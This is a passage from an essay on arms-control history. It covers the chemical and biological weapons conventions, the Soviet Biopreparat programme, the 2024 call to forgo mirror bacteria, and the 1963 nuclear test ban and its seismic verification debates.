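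Most of the evidence from Ukraine concerns milder agents. In November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025, OPCW teams reported that samples from the front line contained CS, a tear gas that the convention forbids as a method of warfare. The teams had no mandate to say who had used it. The United States has accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. In July 2025 Dutch and German intelligence services described Russian use of chemical agents as widespread. Ukraine counted about 9,000 incidents and attributed at least three deaths directly to them. Russia denies the accusations and makes the same ones against Ukraine.

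The breaches have brought modest penalties. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and Russia failed to win re-election to the organisation's executive council in 2023, but neither penalty stopped the conduct that prompted it.

### How stigma and law worked together

Stigma influenced governments even where the law did not bind them. The United States kept to a policy of no first use of lethal gas for decades before it was bound by the Geneva Protocol, and governments that use gas today almost always deny it. But the stigma applied to using gas, and it coexisted with huge stockpiles, steady research and a proud chemical corps. The large stockpiles disappeared only after the law banned possession and required inspections.

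Law also strengthened the stigma by marking gas out as a distinct kind of weapon. Without the declaration of 1899 and the protocol that drew on it, governments might have come to treat gas as one more unpleasant weapon, as the experts of 1922 recommended. Stigma in turn made the convention easier to negotiate, because few governments wanted to defend gas in public. Law and stigma together work least well against chlorine and tear gas, which have everyday uses and arouse less horror than nerve agents. Armies have used these chemicals most in recent years.

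Public opinion does not simply follow the law. *Too Brutal for War*, a survey experiment in the *Journal of Peace Research*, asked Americans about hypothetical strikes with conventional, nuclear, chemical, biological, cluster and cyber weapons. Its conjoint design varied the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the effectiveness of the strike independently, to separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of its consequences. Respondents had a clear ranking of weapon types, with nuclear weapons at the bottom. They often preferred a strike with a higher-ranked weapon even when it would be less effective, or kill more civilians, than one with a lower-ranked weapon.

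The result supports Price and Tannenwald's view that stigma attaches to whole categories of weapon and depends only loosely on the harm done. Chemical weapons are banned almost everywhere, while nine states still have nuclear weapons, which respondents disliked more. Answers about hypothetical strikes are a rough guide to what voters would accept in a war. They are an even weaker guide to weapons development, because respondents judged strikes and were not asked whether chemists should work on such weapons.

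## Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of germ weapons and gas, and several governments went on to develop germ weapons. In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), the biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker describes how a Japanese army doctor, Shiro Ishii, ran a secret centre in occupied Manchuria that tested lethal bacteria on prisoners. In 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Chinese towns. Fear of a German programme that never produced a usable weapon led Britain to start its own in 1934, and Canada and the United States followed. After the war American intelligence agents found Ishii and gave him immunity from prosecution in exchange for his data.

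The two superpowers later responded to the norm against biological weapons in opposite ways. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty against them in 1972 but still built the largest programme in history.

### A petition that changed nothing

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist already known for a classic experiment on how DNA copies itself, took up the subject by chance. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls a summer job in 1963 at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency assigned him nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. On a tour of Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, he asked why one building produced anthrax spores. The colonel showing him round said that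 anthrax would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs.

Meselson thought this was an excellent reason to stop. He argued that the United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so above all it should not introduce a cheap substitute. Officials who did not care whether germ weapons were immoral could still accept the argument, because it was based only on American self-interest.

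In 1966 he and a Harvard colleague, John Edsall, started a petition to President Lyndon Johnson. It asked for a White House study of policy on chemical and biological weapons, an end to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a declaration that the United States would not start chemical or biological warfare. More than 5,000 scientists signed, including 17 Nobel laureates, according to the press release *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967). The petition was delivered on 14 February 1967.

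Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, met the group and took it seriously. In a memo that afternoon, *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, Hornig (1967) told the president that the petition was not simply a disguised attack on the war. He suggested a public promise not to use such weapons first, with an exception for tear gas and herbicides. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already agreed to similar wording but did not want to push it against the objections of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Johnson marked neither of the two options the memo gave him to approve.

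### Dead sheep and a new president

In 1968 nerve gas drifted from an army test site in Utah and killed about 3,000 sheep. The army at first denied carrying out a test. After a television documentary covered the incident early the next year, Congressman Richard McCarthy's wife asked him what he knew about such weapons. He knew nothing, and became one of the most persistent critics of the weapons programme. Time's *The Dilemma of Chemical Warfare* reported on an army plan to send about 809 railway carloads of obsolete gas across the country and dump it in the Atlantic. In July 1969 Americans learned of an accident with a chemical weapon on Okinawa. The Japanese government had not known that the United States kept chemical weapons there.

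All of these incidents involved chemical weapons. But the press and Congress treated "chemical and biological warfare" as a single subject, so the biological programme shared the blame for them.

*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) shows from declassified papers that Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review on 30 April 1969 because he expected more criticism. Meselson testified to a Senate committee the same day. He also now had a route to the president through the new national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, who had worked in the next building at Harvard and eaten lunch in the same kitchen. When they met by chance at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers. Meselson also gave him a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel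 about a lethal microbe from space. Kissinger later told him that the novel had made a big impression on Nixon.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the biological weapons so that the United States could answer a Soviet attack in kind. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists that Meselson contributed to, recommended destroying the whole stock. It argued that the weapons were slow to act, unpredictable and hard to store, and added little for a country with nuclear bombs. Laird's analysts largely agreed with the scientists, and he withdrew the Joint Chiefs' paper. At the final meeting on 18 November, only General Earle Wheeler, the Joint Chiefs' chairman, spoke for keeping the programme, and he didn't press the point. Nixon remarked that "the public relations aspect is very important". A week later he renounced all biological weapons and restricted research to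 defence.

### Whether the scientists were necessary

One common account holds that the scientists' advocacy was necessary for this decision but not sufficient. The failed petition of 1967 is good evidence that it was not sufficient. The scientists had much the same arguments then, and many signatures, but they lacked a scandal, a friend in the White House and a defence secretary willing to overrule the generals.

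It is harder to show that the scientists were necessary to Nixon's decision. Without the advisory committee, he would have heard mainly the military's view of what the weapons could do, and the scientists supplied a reason for giving them up that a conservative president could use. But he also had other reasons to do so. Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in July. Meselson himself recalls that Fort Detrick had great trouble persuading any of the services to buy what it developed. Tucker suspects that Nixon also wanted to deflect criticism of herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam while keeping the option of new chemical weapons, which the Pentagon considered more important. An administration looking for a concession that gave up little might have chosen this one without Meselson. It might also have kept a smaller programme with factories in reserve, so the scientists' main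 effect was probably to make the renunciation more complete.

The decision on toxins, the poisons that living things produce, is the clearest case of one scientist changing the result. Nixon's first announcement left them out. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep them, and a compromise would have allowed synthetic toxins. Meselson wrote a paper for Kissinger with technical sections on the weight of shells and how toxins enter the body. He also quoted a *Washington Post* editorial's question about how the president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. In February 1970 Nixon banned military toxins however they were made. Kissinger later told Meselson that the passage on the president's credibility was the only part that had mattered to Nixon. This is Meselson's own recollection of events half a century earlier, though a copy of the paper marked up by Kissinger's assistant survives.

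Public disgust had put both the biological and chemical weapons programmes under review, but their military value determined which one survived. Nerve gas had killed the sheep, and the petition had condemned both kinds of weapon. Yet the armed forces wanted chemical weapons, and Nixon kept the stockpile while promising not to use it first.

Officials may have understated the military value of biological weapons in public. Nixon described the weapons as unpredictable and liable to start global epidemics. Tucker calls these reasons "demonstrably false", because large trials in the Pacific had shown that the effects were fairly predictable, and none of the diseases in the American arsenal spread from person to person. He thinks Nixon was sending other countries a misleading message that such weapons were not worth having. Unlike armies that gave up weapons that did not work, the United States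 gave up one that did, because it had a better weapon and wanted to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap one.

The activity did shrink. The army destroyed its stock in 1971 and 1972 and converted its factories, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. But Nixon's order still allowed whatever offensive research was necessary to develop defences, and in 1975 a Senate committee found that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had ignored the order and kept a small collection of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax.

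### The Biological Weapons Convention

Negotiators had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together. Britain's proposal separated them because Britain thought a ban on biological weapons alone would be easier to agree. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the Soviet government opposed this until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments dropped the British draft's ban on research. Leitenberg says they also removed on-site inspection, though historians disagree about whether the draft had included it. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

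Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban depends on purpose, much like the one in the later chemical treaty, but it is harder to enforce because quantity is weaker evidence of intent. A biological laboratory needs only a small sample and can produce more later.

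Unlike the chemical treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention has no international inspectorate. It has a handful of staff, and its budget in 2019 was about $1.4 million. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused government or an ally may hold a veto. In 2022 Russia complained about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, but only China joined it in voting for an investigation.

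### Biopreparat

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the Soviet programme to a secret decree of 1928, more than forty years before the treaty opened for signature. In the 1930s the secret police made imprisoned microbiologists work in groups, and some willingly stayed on at the same institutions after their release.

At the end of 1971, four months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the country's biological weapons programme. Some of the pressure came from Soviet biologists, at a time when American scientists were arguing their government out of germ weapons. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, partly because the state had suppressed genetics under Stalin, and leading scientists wanted money for the new techniques of genetic engineering. Zilinskas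 writes that they "play[ed] the military card" by persuading the leadership that the field had uses in war. Leitenberg likewise counts a small group of senior members of the Academy of Sciences among those who kept the programme going.

In 1973 the government founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. *Biological Weapons*, a guide by the Federation of American Scientists, says about half the staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures and antidotes. The cover was therefore partly true, which made it hard to expose. The ministries of health and agriculture and the Academy of Sciences housed other parts of the work. At its peak the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight factories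 were ready to begin mass production if war approached.

Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn how the leadership made its decisions, and they heard that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, writes in *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick. He changed his mind after joining a Soviet delegation that toured former American weapons sites in December 1991 and found no programme. He left for the United States the next year.

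American intelligence had encouraged this belief. For some time after November 1969, a double agent kept passing Moscow false reports that the United States had a secret biological programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, quotes them calling the deception "a horrendous mistake". Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reported their suggestion that it may have led to a large expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. But Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that, based on his interviews with former Soviet officials, he did not think the deception had affected the decision to violate the treaty. He found no mention of it in the Central Committee papers he had seen, which date from 1986 to 1992. The two views are compatible, since false reports could have enlarged one part of a programme that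 Moscow had already decided to expand.

The belief that the other side was secretly building the same weapons may have mattered more to the scientists than to the Politburo. A biologist who held it could see the treaty as a fraud and the work as defence of the country. Shared norms are weak when people think everyone else is breaking them, and secrecy kept Soviet biologists from finding out that they were wrong.

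### Sverdlovsk, the defectors and the admission

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected a military laboratory in the city and asked for an explanation, but it had no right to send inspectors. Meselson, who had done much to end the American programme, found the Soviet account plausible through the 1980s.

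Meselson was able to visit Sverdlovsk in 1992. The security police had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden notes and tissue samples. Meselson's team interviewed relatives and mapped where the victims had been in the first days of April 1979. Meselson and colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that farm animals had died further along the same line. Outsiders could not check an accident that had killed dozens of people in a large city until thirteen years later, after the Soviet Union had ended.

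Western governments learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American officials then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme, as many as fifteen times by Leitenberg's count. Gorbachev denied that it existed, but Politburo papers show that he knew about it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes other internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to maintain the cover-up. The military was also lying to Gorbachev, so he may not have known everything.

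Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and promised to abolish it. He left the officials who had run it in their jobs. In September Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Western money helped convert many of the civilian institutes to ordinary research, and foreigners could visit those, but three military laboratories stayed closed to them.

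### Did the ban drive the work underground?

The Soviet programme was secret from its first decree in 1928, when no treaty forbade biological weapons research. This complicates its use as the standard example of a ban that merely pushed an activity into hiding. In 1938 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, boasted that the country was "fully prepared" to answer germ warfare in kind, and Zilinskas writes that Kremlin leaders considered this a gross indiscretion. The American programme was nearly as secret while it was legal. In 1950 the navy released bacteria, which it believed harmless, over San Francisco without telling the residents. Stigma gives governments a reason to hide weapons work in addition to the ordinary military ones.

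The convention probably changed how the Soviet Union kept its program secret. A government that had promised to have no biological weapons needed an innocent explanation for employing thousands of biologists, and Biopreparat provided one. The military might have used civilian institutes even without the convention, because they could more easily obtain the skills and equipment it needed. But from 1975 any disclosure would show that Moscow had broken its promise, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to lie to other heads of government and to keep lying after Pasechnik had told Britain the truth.

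The ban therefore neither created the secret programme nor stopped it from growing. Its main effect on the Soviet Union was to make being found out more damaging, and for nearly twenty years the leadership thought that risk was worth taking.

### Would inspectors have made the difference?

The Biological Weapons Convention gave no right of inspection, so Soviet leaders ran little risk in breaking it. Inspectors allowed into Sverdlovsk within weeks of the 1979 anthrax outbreak could have interviewed hospital staff and counted graves. Even a refusal to admit them would have given other governments grounds for suspicion.

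But the Soviet Union rejected intrusive inspection on its territory until the late 1980s, so insisting on inspections in 1972 would probably have meant no treaty. Inspectors would also have struggled to identify weapons work at Biopreparat, because it also made medicines and much of the incriminating equipment had legitimate uses.

Iraq shows what inspectors can do under the best conditions. It had signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after its defeat in the Gulf War, and by then it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin and loaded them into bombs and missile warheads. UN inspectors had the right to go almost anywhere, but for four years Iraq denied having an offensive programme and presented its main factory as an animal feed plant. The inspectors found that it had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals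 could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making the agents. It admitted filling weapons with them a few weeks later, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law had fled to Jordan. Patient accounting had exposed the programme before he defected, but it required far greater powers than any government is likely to grant in peacetime.

South Africa joined the convention in 1975 and started a secret chemical and biological programme, Project Coast, in 1981. A cardiologist, Wouter Basson, ran it through front companies, and some of its work was on poisons for killing opponents of apartheid. Most of what the public knows came out at the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission in 1998. South Africa's medical regulator found Basson guilty of unprofessional conduct in 2013, about two decades after the programme closed, but he was still treating patients years later.

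Meselson thinks an unverified treaty is still worth having, for a reason he credits to a former Soviet negotiator. Committees decide whether to build such weapons, and when the generals are in favour, someone from the foreign ministry can ask what will happen if other countries find out. This objection has some force with governments that need others to believe them. It failed in Moscow in 1971, though by November 1986 the Politburo was considering a proposal to destroy the stockpile and keep the rest of the programme.

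### How many governments have tried

In their introduction to the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), Nathan Paxton and Jaime Yassif cite what they describe as the most comprehensive unclassified study, which found that 44 countries have come under suspicion of seeking biological weapons since 1915. Twenty-three had a programme or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. The secrecy that can hide violations therefore also leads to false accusations. The Soviet Union made many false accusations, including a fabricated charge that the United States had used germ weapons in Korea.

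Most of the countries that had programmes had given them up by the time they joined the convention. The treaty may have recorded decisions that governments had already made for other reasons, or the prospect of it may have helped them decide. Tucker believes that many more states would have pursued the weapons if the United States had not discredited them. That seems plausible, particularly for countries that looked to the great powers to judge what a modern arsenal needed, but we cannot know how many programmes governments would otherwise have started.

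The strongest evidence for stigma in *The Biological Weapons Taboo* (Bentley, 2023) is what happened after the Soviet programme came to light. The United States did not restart its own programme, and other governments condemned the weapons more loudly. Bentley is right that a mere bargain ought to weaken when one party is found to have cheated for two decades. But the United States had already decided that it did not need the weapons, and by the time Yeltsin admitted to the programme, the Soviet Union no longer existed. The stigma would have faced a harder test if the programme had been exposed while the Soviet Union was still a hostile power.

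Stigma did not deter Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected the end of the world. It had money and trained scientists, but its several attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed because it lacked skill. Members then killed 13 people in 1995 by releasing nerve gas in the Tokyo subway.

Meselson argues that the first step towards a biological weapon is someone's decision to have one, and that articles warning about the danger may give the wrong person the idea. He says he kept most of his own writing private for this reason. But his private papers succeeded in 1969 only after television and Congress had made the subject impossible for the White House to ignore.

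### What laboratory rules did to ordinary research

In 2001 someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attack came out of the defensive research that Nixon had preserved.

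Congress responded with laws in 2001 and 2002 that restricted work with listed dangerous pathogens. Laboratories had to register, their staff had to pass security checks, and the rules barred some foreigners from handling the organisms. Many microbiologists feared that researchers would abandon the field.

*Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research in the United States* (Dias et al., 2010) analysed scientific papers on anthrax and the Ebola virus from before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that the laws did not cover, as a comparison. After 2002, more authors published more papers on both pathogens, new people joined the field, and more institutions worked together. Contrary to some predictions, research did not concentrate in a few privileged laboratories.

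The study found that authors left the restricted fields faster than before, which did not happen with the comparison bacterium. The research money spent per paper rose roughly two to five times. Collaboration with foreign scientists also shrank in one category of anthrax research, which did not require live and virulent bacteria.

The laws coincided with a surge in government funding for biodefence, which makes these results hard to interpret. The money could explain why the field grew despite the rules. It could also explain part of the apparent loss of efficiency, because new funds pay for buildings and equipment before they produce papers, and later grants on a subject may yield less than earlier ones. Still, the number of papers rose while each became much more expensive. This suggests that the rules made research more expensive and the government covered the difference, so a field without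 such funding might have shrunk.

These were legal rules about who could hold which organisms. Scientists have also tried to write a norm for their own conduct. In 2021 Tianjin University in China, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of scientific academies, completed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. Their ten principles ask scientists and institutions to weigh the risks of misuse before and during research, teach students about these risks, and report concerns. The Chinese and American institutions agreed on the text while their governments were accusing each other over the origin of COVID-19. But the guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalties, and nobody has shown that they have changed what any laboratory does. They would have had little effect on a Soviet biologist who believed that his work was defensive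 and who could have gone to prison for reporting it.

### The convention since the pandemic

The US State Department judged in its April 2025 compliance report that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes. It also said that Iran had not abandoned its intention to do offensive research, and it raised concerns about Chinese work with possible military uses. All four governments deny wrongdoing. The public version contains little of the evidence, and the false American claims about Iraq in 2003 give outsiders reason for caution. The suspicion of Russia has a firmer basis, because Russia never opened the three military laboratories, and under Vladimir Putin its officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

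In 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the administration of George W. Bush rejected a draft protocol that was the closest members of the convention had come to a system of inspections. The administration doubted that inspectors could detect cheating and worried that inspections would expose biodefence secrets and confidential business information. Meselson disputes the concern about business information. He recalls that the American drug companies' association opposed visits without, as far as he knows, asking a single chief executive. After the talks had collapsed, he asked Roy Vagelos, the head of the drug company Merck, who said the company would welcome inspection of its factories because its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories.

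In December 2022 the members set up a working group to address issues including compliance and verification. The group had still not agreed on a text at its sixth session in August 2025. The following month President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI-based verification system. He gave few details of how it would work, and any such system would need data from the laboratories that governments most want to hide.

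Experts disagree about whether the pandemic strengthened the norm. Bentley argues that COVID-19 reinforced the taboo by showing what a biological attack might look like, and she points to American and British strategy papers that now give norms a larger role. These papers show what officials want to say in public, but they are poor evidence about secret programmes, because a government running one would make the same statements. In an essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane suggest that the pandemic's devastation may have made biological weapons more attractive.

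### The call not to create mirror life

In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which nobody yet knows how to make. Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other, and living things use only one of the two. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, for example. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Adamala and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to eat it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants without any natural limit. They estimated that building one was at least a decade away.

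They recommended that nobody try to build a mirror cell unless compelling new evidence shows it to be safe, and that funders refuse to support such work. Their recommendations did not cover mirror-image molecules on their own, some of which could make long-lasting drugs. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. In 2025 an ethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary moratorium.

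Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the rule against making mirror organisms applies whatever the purpose. A well-meaning laboratory would be as dangerous as an army, so nobody has to judge intentions. Restraint is also easier at this stage because few people have the skills, no company earns money from mirror organisms, no army is known to want one, and some of those asking for restraint were among the people best placed to do the work. By contrast, when Szilard asked physicists to keep quiet about fission in 1939, rival groups were already racing to publish.

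For the same reasons, it is too early to call the restraint a success. Few researchers have had to give up anything valuable, and the scientists still disagree about how far short of a living mirror cell the work should stop. The hardest case is the mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machinery that assembles proteins. It would let chemists produce mirror drugs much more cheaply, but it would also bring a self-reproducing mirror cell considerably closer.

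## Nuclear testing

Scientists who opposed nuclear tests in the 1950s could already measure the harm in milk and in children's teeth, whereas those who oppose mirror bacteria, which do not exist, are warning about a harm that may never happen. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, but they continued testing them underground for almost three decades.

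The treaty mainly moved tests underground rather than stopping them, though this did remove the danger that had alarmed the public. Most of the underground tests were not secret, because other countries could record the tremors from the explosions.

### Fallout

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It was about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosion, landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew later died. That May, President Dwight Eisenhower told his advisers that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers" (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). Eisenhower was interested in a pause in testing, but the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the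 tests, denied that they harmed anyone's health, and he was reluctant to overrule it.

Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning American chemist, turned the alarm into a campaign among scientists. In May 1957 he wrote an appeal for an international agreement to stop all tests, and more than 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks. Eisenhower complained of "scientists that seem to be out of their own field of competence". According to the National Library of Medicine, the petition had 9,235 signatures when Pauling presented it to the United Nations on 15 January 1958. Pauling gave a total of 11,021 scientists from 49 countries in his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *Science and Peace* (1963), which probably includes signatures that arrived later.

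Pauling's main argument was that every test spread radiation worldwide and would injure people not yet born. He estimated that the fission products from tests up to 1963 would cause gross defects in about 100,000 children, and that radioactive carbon would affect many more over thousands of years. He warned that the true numbers might be a fifth of his estimates or five times as large. Studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have not found clear evidence of inherited damage, so his genetic estimates were probably too high. The evidence on cancer is stronger, and an American government study tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The physicist Edward Teller, who had promoted the hydrogen bomb, replied to Pauling's side that smoking shortened lives far more, though people had not chosen to consume fallout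 in their milk.

A group of scientists and citizens in St. Louis found a way to measure how much fallout children were absorbing. Strontium-90, one of the radioactive substances in fallout, resembles calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk and settles in growing bones and teeth. A milk tooth therefore records how much of it a child absorbed in early life. From December 1958 volunteers collected milk teeth through schools, libraries and dentists, and they had almost 300,000 by 1970. Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* reports that strontium-90 in the teeth increased a hundredfold for children born between 1945 and 1965, and that levels rose and fell with the tests. The group never took an official position on testing, which may have made its findings harder to dismiss.

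The university says the early results helped persuade President John F. Kennedy to negotiate. UNC School of Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* says that the son of the physicians Louise and Eric Reiss, founding members of the group, remembers Kennedy telephoning in 1962 to speak to his mother. It also says that children born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as those born in 1950, and that Kennedy saw the findings. He cannot have seen that comparison, because children born in 1963 had not yet shed their milk teeth when he signed the treaty. Any findings he saw must have concerned children born by about the mid-1950s.

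The declassified papers that Burr and Montford collected put more weight on Kennedy's fear that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and on his particular desire to stop China from getting them. Public fear of fallout probably did more to make a treaty popular and determine which tests it covered than to make Kennedy want one.

### The pause of 1958 to 1961

Scientists inside the American government had a less emotional argument for stopping the tests. In April 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe advised that if both sides went on testing, the United States would quickly lose its technical lead. Like Meselson's case against anthrax a decade later, this argument rested on American self-interest.

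The Soviet Union had announced on 31 March that it would stop testing if the others did. It had just finished a long series of tests, and Eisenhower called the offer a gimmick. But by August he had agreed to a one-year moratorium that would start when negotiations opened in Geneva that autumn. All three powers hurried to finish more tests before the moratorium began.

*Nuclear explosions, 1945–2017*, Fedchenko's count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 116 explosions by the three powers in 1958, none in 1959 or 1960, and 246 in 1961 and 1962 combined. Khrushchev ended the moratorium in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and the Soviet Union carried out 59 explosions by the end of the year. It could hardly have carried out so many unless preparations had continued during the pause. Pauling estimated that the tests of 1961 and 1962 accounted for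 three quarters of the explosive power of all tests up to 1963. The moratorium stopped the explosions for almost three years, but it left the laboratories and their plans intact, and many of the tests may only have been postponed.

### Why the 1963 treaty left out underground tests

Other countries can detect a test in the air by collecting its debris far from the site. If a test is deep enough underground, the debris stays trapped there, so they have to rely on seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

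In 1958 experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should move upwards first at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should move it downwards first at some of them. The method needs clear signals at several stations, and Western experts pointed out that anyone could reverse a station's readings by switching a few wires. They therefore objected to relying on stations staffed by the suspected country.

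There was almost no experience to settle the argument, because the first fully contained underground explosion, Rainier, had taken place in Nevada only in September 1957. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had not detected it beyond 400 kilometres, then had to change the figure to 3,700 after scientists protested.

*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that two American physicists calculated it would take about 650 seismic stations to identify 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton, roughly a fifteenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations, which raised the lower limit from one kiloton to five. Each year, about 20 events would still go unexplained by the Soviet estimate, or 100 by the American one. The Americans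 wanted inspectors to visit the sites of these events, but the Soviet Union wanted a veto over these visits.

Negotiators spent much of the next five years arguing over the number of inspection visits. The Americans first asked for 20 a year and had come down to seven by the spring of 1963. Khrushchev offered two or three, and at times none. He called the inspectors spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had also seen inspection as a way to open up Soviet society. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections in July 1963 but accepted a limited ban without them.

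The technical objection proved largely mistaken. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even without the proposed network, which would have made monitoring about ten times better. Yet the superpowers kept testing for more than twenty years after detection had improved, so doubts about seismology cannot have been the only obstacle. The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Kennedy that they needed tests "in all environments" to stay ahead, and they supported the limited treaty only after he accepted conditions about further testing and better monitoring.

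The three governments signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris leaves the country. The treaty has no inspectors, and both superpowers sometimes broke the rule on debris. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" under which they spared each other public criticism.

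### What stopped and what carried on

These totals come from Fedchenko's yearly figures. A few of the explosions counted as atmospheric took place under water, and the American total includes the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

| Country | In the air, 1945–63 | Underground, 1945–63 | In the air, 1964–2017 | Underground, 1964–2017 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 217 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
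| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| France | 4 | 5 | 46 | 155 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 23 | 22 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| North Korea | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Total** | **461** | **141** | **69** | **1,387** |

The three original parties never tested in the air again. Fallout declined as they added little more and the debris already released decayed. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the average person's yearly dose from tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, peaked at 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 and was 0.01 in 1999. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health, and the evidence supports them.

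The figures show no slowdown in weapons development. The three powers averaged about 31 explosions a year from 1945 to 1963, including the years of the pause, and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons programmes. Burr and Montford say the treaty even helped those programmes by making underground tests routine.

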